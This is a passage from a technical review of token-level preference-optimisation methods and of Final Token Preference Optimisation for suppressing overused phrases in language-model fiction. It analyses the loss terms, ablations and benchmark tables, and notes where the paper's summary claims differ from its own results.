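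This also affects any opening text that the two answers share. Ordinary DPO raises and lowers the probability of those tokens equally, whereas GAW-PO lowers it less than it raises it, and the difference acts like supervised training on the shared words. Some of the method's stability may come from this. But Dutulescu and colleagues also tried random weights and uniform weights with the same average, and both did worse, so the gradients do contribute useful information.

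The comparison of GAW-PO with DPO used Olmo-3-7B, an open model, trained on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. At a β of 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 and DPO averaged 41.02. Two benchmarks, one in reasoning and one in coding, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the net gain. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 3.5 points below DPO and also below the model before preference training.

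The strongest competing token-weighting method, TIS-DPO, averaged 41.34. It takes its weights from the difference between two contrasting language models. Another, AAO, gives lower weights to tokens that closely match a token in the other answer, but it ignores their context. In an arithmetic problem, it could therefore give a wrong "2" a low weight because the correct answer contains a "2" elsewhere.

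The two methods differed much more when a lower β let the model move further from the reference model. DPO performed best at a β of about 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.8, at 0.002, which was higher than DPO's average at any setting. Calculating GAW-PO's weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run, but later runs on the same data can reuse them.

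### Weights for unreliable labels

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, start from the problem that some preference labels are wrong. Their method ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a training batch from 0 to 1. It then compares the token at position t of the rejected answer, with rank $F_{l,t}$, to the token at the same position of the preferred answer, with rank $F_{w,t}$:

$$w_t = \gamma\exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big)$$

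PORT reduces the weight when the model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the preferred one, because the label may be faulty. One caption in the paper shows the exponent with the opposite sign, but only the sign used here fits the stated aim.

Zhu and colleagues derive a theoretical weight that falls as the risk of a wrong label and the size of the gradient increase. Both are hard to compute, so they use the difference in ranks instead. Across 8,752 tokens, this substitute had a correlation of 0.45 with the intended quantity, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Comparing tokens by position is also rough, because the fortieth tokens of two differently worded answers may be unrelated.

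With the published settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, the weights range from 1.11 to 2.02. PORT therefore gives suspect tokens less weight than others but still more than ordinary DPO does. Part of its effect may be the same as raising β.

To test PORT, Zhu and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. For LLaMA2-7B, a judge model preferred PORT's answers in 67.6% of comparisons, against 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, a method that selects which training examples to use. For Qwen3-4B, PORT's 53.6% was well above DPO's 46.3% but about the same as SamS's 53.8%. Every competing method in these tests weights or selects whole answers, so the results do not show whether PORT's weights are better than those of other token-level methods.

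### Weights that change during training

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, found that the important tokens change during training. Of the tokens that their method ranked in the top fifth early in training, only about a third were still there at the end. Masks and weights computed in advance can't reflect this change, so Se-DPO recalculates the weights at every step after a warm-up period. A small network sets each weight based on how much the token's log-probability has changed relative to the reference model and how uncertain the reference model is at that position. The weights in each answer always average 1, so the network cannot reduce the loss by shrinking them all.

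With Llama-3-8B, Se-DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%. In a second run, with labels from another reward model, it raised the score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 problem-solving questions, from 30.4% to 42.6%. But on MT-Bench, a third test that uses a judge model, Se-DPO scored 6.9 and 7.4 in the two runs, below both DPO's 8.2 and 8.0 and the model's score of 7.9 before any preference training.

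In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier token-level methods, including TIS-DPO, for spreading a preference between whole answers over their tokens. They instead assume a separate preference at every position, where the token from the preferred answer is preferred to the one from the rejected answer. Because the two tokens follow different text, some terms that would cancel after a shared prefix remain, and the method has to estimate a correction for them. Single-token pairs share a prefix, so they do not need this correction.

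### Applying these rules to an overused phrase

These methods mostly aim to improve general preference scores or task results, and none of the comparisons above counted how often a model used a particular phrase. A model could win more often on AlpacaEval 2 and still overuse a name such as "Elara". LPO comes closest to phrase suppression because it targets one specified fault.

Some of the rules would even work against phrase suppression. Suppose the rejected answer is a story about Princess Elara, a name the model gave a probability of 91%, and the preferred answer is the same story about Nadia, at 4.5%. ConfPO would probably skip "Elara", because 91% is likely to be above the average for the response. PORT would reduce the weight at that position, because a rejected token far more probable than the preferred one looks like a labelling error. Both rules weaken the signal when the model strongly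 favours the rejected token, even though that strong preference is the reason for suppressing the phrase.

A mask based on differences would select every mention of the name "Elara". Once a story has introduced Elara, using her name again is correct, and penalising the later mentions could teach the model to be inconsistent. The frequency mask would keep "Elara" in the sum along with thousands of other uncommon tokens, so it would barely localise the signal.

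| Method | What picks the tokens | What protects the rest | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | Differences between insecure and corrected code | Supervised term on unmarked tokens of the preferred response | Security flaws, coding tests |
| Pivotal token search | Estimated effect on the chance of success | Training focuses on the tokens it finds | Probability of the target response, as part of the search |
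| ConfPO | The model's own probabilities | Zero weight on tokens above the average probability | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
| Frequent-token masking | Token counts in the training data | Zero weight on about 50 common tokens, reference model | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench |
| GAW-PO | Similarity between gradients | Weaker penalties on rejected tokens, reference model | 11 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning |
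| PORT | Probability ranks within a batch | Reference model | Reward scores, win rates and safety with wrong labels |
| Se-DPO | A small network, updated during training | Average weight fixed at 1, reference model | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench |

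## Final-token preference optimisation, term by term

Each FTPO training example ends at the one position that matters, so FTPO needs no rule for choosing tokens within a response. Its loss only has to control how far the logits at that position move. Paech and colleagues build it from three terms. The preference term, $\mathcal{L}_{pref}$, raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one. The target penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{target}$, discourages large changes in the logits of those tokens, and the non-target penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{nontarget}$, discourages changes in all the other logits. The total loss is the preference term plus the two penalties, weighted by $\lambda_{target}$ and $\lambda_{nontarget}$ respectively.

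### The preference term

Let r be the rejected token and C the set of chosen tokens. The lead of a chosen token c is the difference between the current logits, $\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$, and it is negative while the rejected token is ahead. The preference term is a weighted average over the chosen tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pref} = \frac{\sum_{c\in C} w_c\;\text{softplus}\big((m-\Delta_c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c\in C} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m},\,0,\,1\right)$$

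Softplus is the function $\log(1+e^x)$. It is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. The margin m is the lead at which a chosen token counts as having won. It is 2 logits by default, and τ is fixed at 1. The clamp limits values to between 0 and 1. With the default margin, the weight $w_c$ is therefore 1 when the chosen token's lead is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the lead grows from 0 to 2, and stays at 0 for larger leads.

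For a single chosen token, this is close to the DPO loss. Softplus of $m-\Delta$ equals $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$, so the formula is DPO's with β = 1 and with $\Delta-m$ in place of s. But s is the change in the gap since training began, whereas Δ is the chosen token's current lead. If a rejected token starts 8 logits ahead, the gap has to change by 10 before the chosen token leads by 2. If it starts 1 ahead, a change of 3 is enough. Some chosen tokens may lead by more than 2 from the start, since the sampler draws tokens at random and can begin a banned phrase with a token that was not the most likely. FTPO leaves those chosen tokens alone, while DPO would push them further up.

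FTPO can also raise several alternatives at once. In the four-token example, with logits of 5 for the rejected token, 3 for A, 2.5 for B and 2 for the unrelated token, A has a lead of −2 and B of −2.5. The first pushes on the logits are:

| Loss | Rejected | Chosen A | Chosen B | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with A as the chosen token, β = 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| FTPO preference term | −0.99 | +0.49 | +0.49 | 0 |

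The chosen tokens share the upward push, while the rejected token receives all of the downward push. With four chosen tokens equally far behind the rejected one, the rejected logit would fall four times as fast as each chosen logit rose. In Gemma 3 12B, rejected logits fell by 3.93 on average and chosen logits rose by 1.23, a ratio of about three. That is reasonably close to four, given that real logits do not move independently.

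Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 post about using FTPO against endless repetition, explains that having several chosen tokens spreads the probability over a group, so that training does not replace one overused token with another. The margin supports this because once A leads by 2, it receives no further push, even if B has not yet reached that lead.

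### How the push stops

A lead of 2 logits makes a chosen token about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. If four alternatives each led by exactly 2 logits and no other token had any probability, the rejected token would have a probability of 3.3%. FTPO therefore makes the opening of a banned phrase unlikely but not impossible. Min-p sampling at 0.1 would not remove the rejected token in this example, because it removes only tokens more than about 2.3 logits below the most likely one.

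Paech and colleagues describe the weight $w_c$ as a taper that gradually shrinks the loss as the lead approaches the margin. The formula they print does not have this effect. It divides by the sum of the weights, so when only one chosen token is still short of the margin, its weight appears above and below the line and cancels. The table gives the size of the push on such a token, with the weight treated as a fixed number when taking the gradient:

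| Lead of the chosen token | Weight $w_c$ | Push by the printed formula | Push without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are useful when several chosen tokens are short of the margin, because they give a larger share of the push to those furthest behind. But the shares always add up to one, so the downward push on the rejected token stays above 0.5 until the last chosen token reaches the margin, then drops to zero at once. Dividing by the number of chosen tokens instead would produce the gradual taper that Paech and colleagues describe.

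When every chosen token leads by at least 2, the printed formula divides zero by zero, so a working program must handle that case separately. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator would avoid the error, but the weight would still cancel until the lead was very close to 2.

The paper also does not specify whether the gradient is taken through the weights, which affects training. Suppose A leads by 1 and B trails by 1. If the gradient is taken through the weights, a larger lead for A reduces A's weight, so B's worse score counts for more in the average. The loss then rises as A improves, and the next training step would push A's logit down. Treating the weights as constants avoids this.

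An abrupt stop is probably harmless if the steps are small, since a token would pass the margin only slightly before its push ended. Winning tokens stop contributing with or without the taper, which is the important property. *SLIME* (2026) proposes a preference loss for whole responses and also uses a hard margin as a strict cut-off. It adds a softplus penalty against extremely low token probabilities, because pushing rejected text down indiscriminately makes a model less fluent. FTPO has no such floor for the rejected token's probability, and relies on the margin and a penalty for moving that token's logit.

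### The penalties on drift

The rejected token and the chosen tokens together form the target set T, and all other tokens form the set N. With $z^{ref}$ for the logits of the reference model, the two penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{target} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\big(|z_j-z_j^{ref}|-\tau_{target},\,0\big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{nontarget} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\big(z_j-z_j^{ref}\big)^2$$

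The target penalty applies only to logit movement beyond a threshold, $\tau_{target}$. In the configuration for Gemma, this threshold is 0.5, so a target logit can move by up to 0.5 in either direction without penalty. The non-target penalty applies to any movement and has eight times the weight, with $\lambda_{nontarget}$ at 0.4 and $\lambda_{target}$ at 0.05.

Suppose training has changed the four logits from 5, 3, 2.5 and 2 to 2, 4, 3.5 and 2. The rejected token has moved by 3 and the chosen tokens by 1 each, so 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5 lie outside the free zone. With the default settings, the loss changes as follows:

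| Term, including its λ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 4.265 | 0.974 |
| Target penalty | 0 | 0.113 |
| Non-target penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.265 | 1.087 |

A now leads by 2, so the preference term no longer acts on it. B leads by only 1.5, so the term still pushes B up and the rejected token down by 0.62 each. The target penalty pushes the rejected logit back up by 0.08, which only slightly slows its fall. If $\lambda_{target}$ were 0.4, the upward push would be 0.67, and the rejected logit would start to rise again.

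The non-target penalty is stricter for the vocabulary as a whole but very weak for any single token, because it averages over all non-target tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and one unrelated token rises from 0.1% to 30% probability, an increase of about 6 logits. This adds only 0.00015 to the loss, whereas a chosen token in a target set of five would add about 0.3 if its logit rose by the same amount. The penalty does restrain changes shared by many logits, which are common because changing the internal state moves all logits together. If every non-target logit fell by 1, the penalty would add 0.4 to the loss. However, it does little to prevent likelihood displacement in which probability moves to one unexpected token, as it did from " No" to " no" in the experiments of Razin and colleagues.

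Both penalties also apply only at the last position of each training example, so they do not measure changes to the logits elsewhere in the text or in texts that contain no banned phrase. The training examples partly compensate by limiting each other's effects. "Elara" is a non-target token wherever the banned phrase begins with a different word, so those examples discourage a fall in its score. But it is only one of many thousands of tokens in each average, so this effect is weak.

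### Localised in logits but not in probabilities

The changed logits correspond to these probabilities:

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5.0 | 2.0 | 78.9% | 7.2% |
| Chosen A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| Chosen B | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Unrelated | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.9% | 7.2% |

The unrelated token's logit is unchanged, but its probability has nearly doubled because it receives some of the probability that the favourite lost. Every token with an unchanged logit gains by the same factor, about 1.8, so the update is localised in the logits but not in the probabilities.

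The unrelated tokens keep their odds relative to each other, so their ranking does not change. But a bad continuation among them also becomes 1.8 times as likely. Raising the chosen tokens' logits limits this side effect. If training had lowered the rejected logit to 2 and left the other logits unchanged, the unrelated token would have reached 15.7%.

### Squared logit error or KL divergence

Paech and colleagues avoid the usual way of keeping a model near its reference, which is to penalise the KL divergence. They argue that a large change to the target logits shifts so much probability that a KL penalty would put compensating pressure on unrelated logits. A penalty on the logits themselves does not create this pressure.

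We can test this argument at the new logits of the four-token example. The paper does not specify the direction of the KL divergence, so the table gives the pushes from both, along with those from FTPO's own penalties:

| Penalty | Rejected | Chosen A | Chosen B | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | +0.72 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| $D_{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{ref})$, the usual direction in RLHF | +0.26 | −0.19 | −0.12 | +0.05 |
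| Squared logit error with FTPO's default weights | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |

The argument is correct that both KL penalties push on the unrelated logit even though it has not moved. The first pushes it down, because the push on each logit is the token's old probability minus its new one, and the unrelated token's probability has risen. The second pushes it up, which makes the unrelated token even more likely. A and B now have five times their original probability and the unrelated token only 1.8 times, so moving probability from A and B to the unrelated token reduces the second divergence.

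One argument for the first KL penalty is that readers see probabilities and never see logits. If 3.9% was the right probability for the unrelated token, pushing it back down from 7.2% is reasonable. But the model computes the logit from shared weights, so lowering it after this prefix can also lower it in other texts, where the token's probability had not risen. The logit penalty avoids that risk but allows a small error in the probabilities at one position.

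Liquid AI describes the penalty as "KL-like". The similarity is clearest for small changes, where the KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \pi_{ref}(j)\,\big(d_j-\bar d\,\big)^2$$

Here $d_j$ is the change in the logit of token j, and $\bar d$ is the average change, weighted by the reference probabilities. Like FTPO's penalty, this is a sum of squared logit changes, but KL subtracts the average change first and weights each token by its probability.

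Because KL subtracts the average, it ignores a uniform shift, which adds the same amount to every logit and changes no probability. FTPO penalises such a shift. The logits 1, 3, 2.5 and 1 give the same probabilities as 2, 4, 3.5 and 2, but the FTPO loss is 1.578 for the first set and 1.087 for the second. The penalty therefore rules out some solutions that would produce identical text. Subtracting the average change of the non-target logits before squaring would remove this restriction, but Paech and colleagues do not report testing this version.

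KL would increase much more than logit error when one token's probability suddenly rises, because KL weights tokens by probability. When the unrelated token in the vocabulary of 100,000 goes from 0.1% to 30%, the first KL divergence is 0.35, more than 2,000 times what the same change adds to the FTPO loss. However, logit error gives every token equal weight, while KL is barely affected by changes in tokens that are very unlikely at the training position, even though some of them may be likely in other texts.

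### Training without the safeguards

Paech and colleagues tested two of FTPO's safeguards by training Gemma 3 12B with different settings. Each run used 10,000 examples and stopped early if preference accuracy reached 95%. Preference accuracy is the share of training examples in which the chosen tokens score above the rejected one. They measured the suppression rate, the percentage fall in banned patterns compared with the model before this training, and had GPT-5 score writing quality out of 100.

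| Run | Writing quality | Suppression rate | Examples used before stopping | Change in chosen logits | Change in rejected logits | Change in other logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 67.80 | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| Default settings | 67.89 | 84.51% | 66% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
| Margin of 16 ("no margin clipping") | 19.57 | 98.24% | 37% | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No target penalty ($\lambda_{target}$ = 0) | 39.65 | 94.54% | 46% | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
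| Strong target penalty ($\lambda_{target}$ = 0.4) | 69.68 | 55.86% | 100% | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

With the default settings, training removed most of the banned phrases from the model's output, and its writing scored the same as before. With a margin of 16, the model collapsed into repeating single words. That run's 98% suppression rate is not evidence of success, because text that repeats one word would contain few banned phrases anyway. Longer training does not explain the damage, because both damaged models reached the stopping point after far fewer examples than the default run.

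The paper's text gives a 71% loss of writing quality without the target penalty, but the table shows a fall from 67.80 to 39.65, which is 42%. The 71% loss matches the run with a margin of 16, where the score fell to 19.57. The table is more likely to be right, because one would expect the model that repeated single words to score lowest.

Paech and colleagues treat a margin of 16 as effectively disabling the cut-off. In the printed formula, however, m also appears inside the softplus, so raising it also raises the target lead. Chosen tokens would have to become nearly nine million times as likely as the rejected one. At a lead of 2, where the default run stops pushing, this run still pushes at almost full strength. If one kept m at 2 inside the softplus and removed only the weights, the push would fade to 0.12 at a lead of 4 and 0.02 at a lead of 6, which might be much less destructive.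 The experiment shows that a very large target lead ruins the model, but it does not separate the benefit of a hard cut-off from that of a modest target.

The run without the target penalty is harder to interpret. Its rejected logits fell by 8.31, more than twice as far as in the default run, but much of that was a shift common to all tokens. We can remove the shift by subtracting the change in the other logits:

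| Run | Chosen relative to other tokens | Rejected relative to other tokens | Gain of chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | +1.49 | −3.67 | 5.16 |
| Margin of 16 | +1.83 | −6.67 | 8.50 |
| No target penalty | +0.26 | −5.14 | 5.40 |
| Strong target penalty | +1.11 | −1.57 | 2.68 |

On average, the chosen tokens gained almost as much over the rejected ones without the target penalty as with it, but their gain over the rest of the vocabulary differed. That gain was large with default settings and only a quarter of a logit without the penalty. Without the penalty, the probability that the rejected tokens lost must therefore have gone to unrelated tokens almost as readily as to the good alternatives. This could account for much of the damage to the writing, although averages over a whole vocabulary are weak evidence about the few tokens that the model was likely to choose.

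The shared fall of 3.17 is puzzling. The average squared change is at least the square of the average change, so with $\lambda_{nontarget}$ at 0.4 the non-target penalty should have been at least 4.0. Raising all the logits equally would have removed most of that penalty without affecting any preference. The optimiser may have taken steps too large for the penalty to correct in time, but Paech and colleagues do not discuss this.

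The strong target penalty preserved writing quality but blocked much of the learning. Preference accuracy was only 74% after training on all the examples, and the model kept nearly half of its banned patterns. Its writing score was 1.9 points above the untrained model's, but the table gives only one score per setting and no error margins, so the difference may be due to chance.

These experiments do not include a run without the non-target penalty or one that replaces the logit error with KL. The argument for penalising logits instead of probabilities therefore rests on reasoning such as the four-token calculation, and the default run's good result supports the loss only as a whole.

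### Limits on what training can change

Training combines this loss with limits on which weights can change. In the main experiments, Paech and colleagues froze every layer except the last five and the output layer, to disturb the original weights as little as possible. The frozen layers do most of the processing that turns the text into an internal state.

Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger open model from Meta, began to repeat itself in long stories, so Paech and colleagues restricted training further, to the output layer alone, and suppression reached just 66%. Training only this layer cannot change the model's internal state, which removes the cause of likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues identified for a single pair of tokens. But each token's row in the output layer is used for every text, so training can make "voice" less likely after one prefix and preserve it after another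 only by using differences the frozen layers already produce between the two states.

The trainable layers are updated through LoRA, with ranks between 128 and 512 in the experiments and 256 in the published configuration. These ranks are high for a method meant to change the model as little as possible, but Paech and colleagues found that high ranks let the model reach a higher preference accuracy with less damage. A likely reason is that low-rank changes are harder to confine to the right contexts. At rank 1, LoRA can add only one pattern of changes to the output layer's logits, and the internal state determines only the pattern's size and sign. If the pattern lowers "Elara" by 3 and "voice" by 1 in one text, it must change them in the same three-to-one ratio in every other text. At rank 256, the model can combine 256 such patterns in proportions that vary with the context.

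The configuration stores the frozen weights in 4-bit form to save memory and limits the training text to 2,500 tokens. It calculates the learning rate from the number of examples, the batch size and the LoRA rank, then multiplies the result by 0.08. Training makes at most one pass through the data and stops early if preference accuracy reaches 85%.

This stopping rule depends only on which token is ahead, not on the size of the lead. A chosen token with a lead of 0.1 counts as a win, although the preference term would keep increasing the lead until it reached 2. Early stopping can therefore end the run while many tokens are still short of that margin. In some examples the rejected token is still ahead when training stops, perhaps because it started with a very large lead.

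In principle, the margin should make early stopping unnecessary, since an example produces no preference push once all its chosen tokens have won. Paech and colleagues write that this keeps the model stable even in extended training, and the default run in their ablations reached 95% without damaging the model's writing. But according to a comment in the configuration, a model trained beyond 85% may be overtrained. Liquid AI says that over-training "can happen easily", and stops its anti-repetition runs at 35%.

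This may be because the cut-off applies to each example separately, while all examples share the same weights. The examples whose rejected token is hardest to suppress keep pushing on the weights after the others have stopped, and according to the printed formula they do so at half strength or more until they reach the margin. An adaptive optimiser can amplify this, because its rescaling lets the few remaining examples still change the weights substantially. The drift penalties limit the effects at the training positions, but the main protection for the rest of the model's writing is stopping training in time.

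## How well phrase suppression worked, and at what cost

To test whether FTPO's precautions help, Paech and colleagues compared it with three other ways of enforcing the same banlists: token banning, the Antislop Sampler, and DPO on the same single-token pairs with a β of 0.1. The full comparison used Gemma 3 12B and banlists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. Each version of the model wrote stories for 1,000 prompts drawn from the same Reddit collection as the training prompts but not used in training.

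The tests on Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B were smaller and used FTPO with 1,000 patterns. The paper contains no DPO results for these two models, so FTPO and DPO can be compared only on Gemma.

### What the scores measure

Since a ruined model can also have a high suppression rate, Paech and colleagues needed other scores to detect damage.

OpenAI's GPT-5 assessed writing quality by reading each prompt with its story and giving marks from 0 to 20 for spelling and grammar, formatting faults, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition, and overall quality. The paper gives the results out of 100. Nearly all the criteria concern faults, so the score should reliably detect a damaged model but may not distinguish a decent story from an excellent one.

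In a separate long-form test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged stories of about 30,000 tokens, each written over several turns. The model writing the story reads its earlier text before each new part, so a slight tendency to repeat itself can grow as the story goes on.

Lexical diversity combines six measures of how varied the vocabulary is, scaled so that the untrained model scores 100. One of them, MATTR-500, calculates the share of different words in every stretch of 500 consecutive words, then averages those shares. A stretch with 250 different words scores 0.5. The fixed length matters because all writers repeat more words as a text gets longer. Other measures count how many word pairs and triplets are distinct.

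Two standard tests check for losses outside fiction. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K of school-level maths problems.

### FTPO and DPO on Gemma

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Suppression rate | Writing quality | Long-form score | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 67.80 | 51.3 | 100.0 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.93 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
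| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.31 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.49 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 62.98 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.24 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.61 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO did better than DPO on every measure at every list length. The results for 8,000 banned patterns are the most informative because both methods suppressed almost the same share of them. The model trained with FTPO still scored 12.9 points higher for writing quality, 21.2 higher for diversity and 25.4 higher in the long-form test, so DPO's damage did not come from removing more phrases.

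The damage is clearest in the long-form test. With 2,000 patterns, DPO lowered Gemma's score from 51.3 to 36.6, about the level of the untrained Llama 3.3 70B. With 8,000 patterns, the score fell to barely half its original value. The versions trained with FTPO stayed within four points of the untrained Gemma.

Banning thousands of words could narrow a model's vocabulary even if training did no other harm, which may explain why diversity under FTPO dropped to 95.1 with the longest list. Diversity fell five times as much under DPO, even though DPO suppressed slightly less, so most of that drop must have another cause.

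FTPO's suppression rate fell as the list grew. One likely reason is the limit of 12,000 training examples. If every run had this limit, there were on average at most six examples per pattern for the shortest list and one and a half for the longest. DPO's rate hardly changed, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because DPO's stories also became much less varied, and text that keeps reusing the same words is likely to contain fewer of the thousands of patterns on the list.

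General knowledge followed the opposite trend. The MMLU score fell most with the shortest list, by 3.1 points under FTPO and 4.9 under DPO, and least with the longest. The full MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than one or two points. Both methods show the same trend, so the cause probably lies in the training examples rather than the loss function. A short list may concentrate training on fewer tokens, but Paech and colleagues did not investigate this. GSM8K has only about 1,300 problems, so FTPO's largest drop there, 1.2 points, could be due to chance, but DPO's drop of 4.1 points is probably real.

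### Methods that leave the weights alone

Token banning damaged the writing far more than either training method. With 8,000 patterns, its quality score fell to 28.

The sampler suppressed 100% of the banned patterns at all three list lengths and slightly improved the quality score. By these measures it produced the best text of the four methods, but it slows generation. Suppressing every pattern presumably requires a complete ban, but even the softer ban strength of 0.4 suppresses about as much as FTPO did with the shorter lists. Someone who needs only a few cleaned texts therefore has little reason to train a model.

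### Mistral and Llama

| Model | Suppression rate | Writing quality | Long-form score | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2, untrained | 0% | 72.93 | 56.0 | 100.0 | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, FTPO | 89.5% | 74.60 | 58.4 | 102.1 | 81.1% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 0% | 64.34 | 36.8 | 100.0 | 80.1% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FTPO | 66.4% | 63.16 | 35.6 | 99.7 | 79.9% | 92.3% |

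Mistral Small gave the best overall result, with small gains in all three writing measures and almost no change in the other tests. Llama's scores on the other tests hardly changed either, but it kept a third of its banned patterns because only its output layer was trained. The experiments don't show whether Llama's size made this restriction necessary, since they include no other model as large.

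Paech and colleagues write that FTPO's advantage "generalizes across all evaluated models". The table supports only the narrower claim that FTPO can suppress phrases in three models with little damage. Without DPO runs on Mistral and Llama, it is unclear how large FTPO's advantage over DPO would have been on those models.

### Headline figures and the table

Several of the paper's summary statements differ from its own table:

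| Statement in the paper | Figures for Gemma in the table |
|---|---|
| DPO lowers writing quality by 6 to 15 points | 4.8, 9.6 and 13.2 points |
| DPO loses 15% of writing quality at 80% suppression | 14% at 80.6% suppression, with 4,000 patterns |
| FTPO suppresses 8.5% more than DPO | 10.4, 9.5 and 2.0 percentage points more |
| FTPO stays within 1 to 3% of the baseline on MMLU and GSM8K | Up to 3.1 points lower on MMLU, which is 5% of the baseline score |

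The first difference remains even if "6 to 15 points" is read as percentages of the baseline, because the losses would then be 7, 14 and 19%. None of these errors changes which method did better.

The main claim needs more qualification. In the abstract published at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Paech and colleagues still claim a 90% reduction "while maintaining or improving performance" on GSM8K, MMLU and creative writing. No version of Gemma achieved both that reduction and stable performance. With 2,000 patterns, suppression exceeded 90%, but the model lost 3.1 points on MMLU and 3.8 in the long-form test. With 8,000, the model kept its scores on those tests, but suppression was 83.4%. Mistral Small comes closest to the claim, with 89.5% suppression.

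In *gemma-3-12b-it-antislop*, the trained model's description, Paech warns that the method "won't remove slop entirely" and that it targets words and phrases, not style or theme.

### How far each method can train

The results in the main table depend on when training stopped, so Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma to a series of preference-accuracy targets, using a banlist of 1,000 patterns. With DPO, writing quality fell sharply once preference accuracy, the share of examples in which the chosen tokens were ahead, passed about 40%. FTPO reached nearly 100% with little loss of quality.

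During these runs, the logits kept drifting away from the reference model under DPO but stayed close to it under FTPO. Paech and colleagues think this drift is the main reason DPO damaged the writing. Their experiments support this explanation, since removing FTPO's limits on drift also damaged the writing.

To make the two methods comparable, the paper adjusts their learning rates so that both reach each target after about the same number of examples. This matches the amount of data but not the size of the training steps. If one method needed a much higher learning rate, the larger steps could have caused some of the damage. The paper does not list the rates.

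Paech and colleagues say that they stopped the DPO and FTPO runs in the main table early, at target suppression rates, but they do not give the targets or the preference accuracy each run had reached. If the DPO runs used the published configuration's stopping point of 85%, they continued far beyond the point at which DPO starts to damage Gemma, while FTPO stopped where it works well. A fairer test would plot suppression against writing quality for both methods at every stopping point. The published chart plots quality against preference accuracy, so it does not show how many phrases DPO could have removed before the writing got worse.

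In the guide to the pipeline's code, Paech calls early stopping important and recommends a target of 80 to 90%, or less for models that degrade easily, even though FTPO was found to tolerate nearly 100%.

### Tuning DPO with β

A higher β makes DPO stop changing the model sooner, so raising it might be a simpler way to avoid the damage. Paech and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 on Gemma with 1,000 banned patterns. The lower values noticeably damaged the writing. At 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but DPO suppressed only 74.7% of the patterns. FTPO, trained on the same data, suppressed 94.4% with an equally small loss in quality, so DPO left more than four times as many banned patterns in the text.

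This is better evidence for FTPO than the main table, because it compares the two methods at about the same writing quality, with DPO at the gentlest setting tried. According to the paper, raising β to 1.0 reduced suppression by 15.9%. If the comparison is with the usual setting of 0.1, the run at 0.1 must have suppressed about 89% of the patterns (or 91%, if the figure means percentage points). On a short list, then, ordinary DPO removed nearly as many phrases as FTPO, and its weakness was the damage it caused rather than poor suppression.

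A value between 0.3 and 1.0, a range Paech and colleagues didn't test, may offer a better compromise. Such a value would have to recover most of a 20-point gap in suppression without harming the text, which seems unlikely but would be easy to test.

### Comparisons that are missing

DPO differs from FTPO in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters most. Adding FTPO's drift penalties to DPO would show how much of FTPO's advantage comes from the penalties alone, but the paper reports no such run. It also reports no runs of DPO with the remedies for likelihood displacement that other researchers had already proposed, such as a supervised term on the chosen token.

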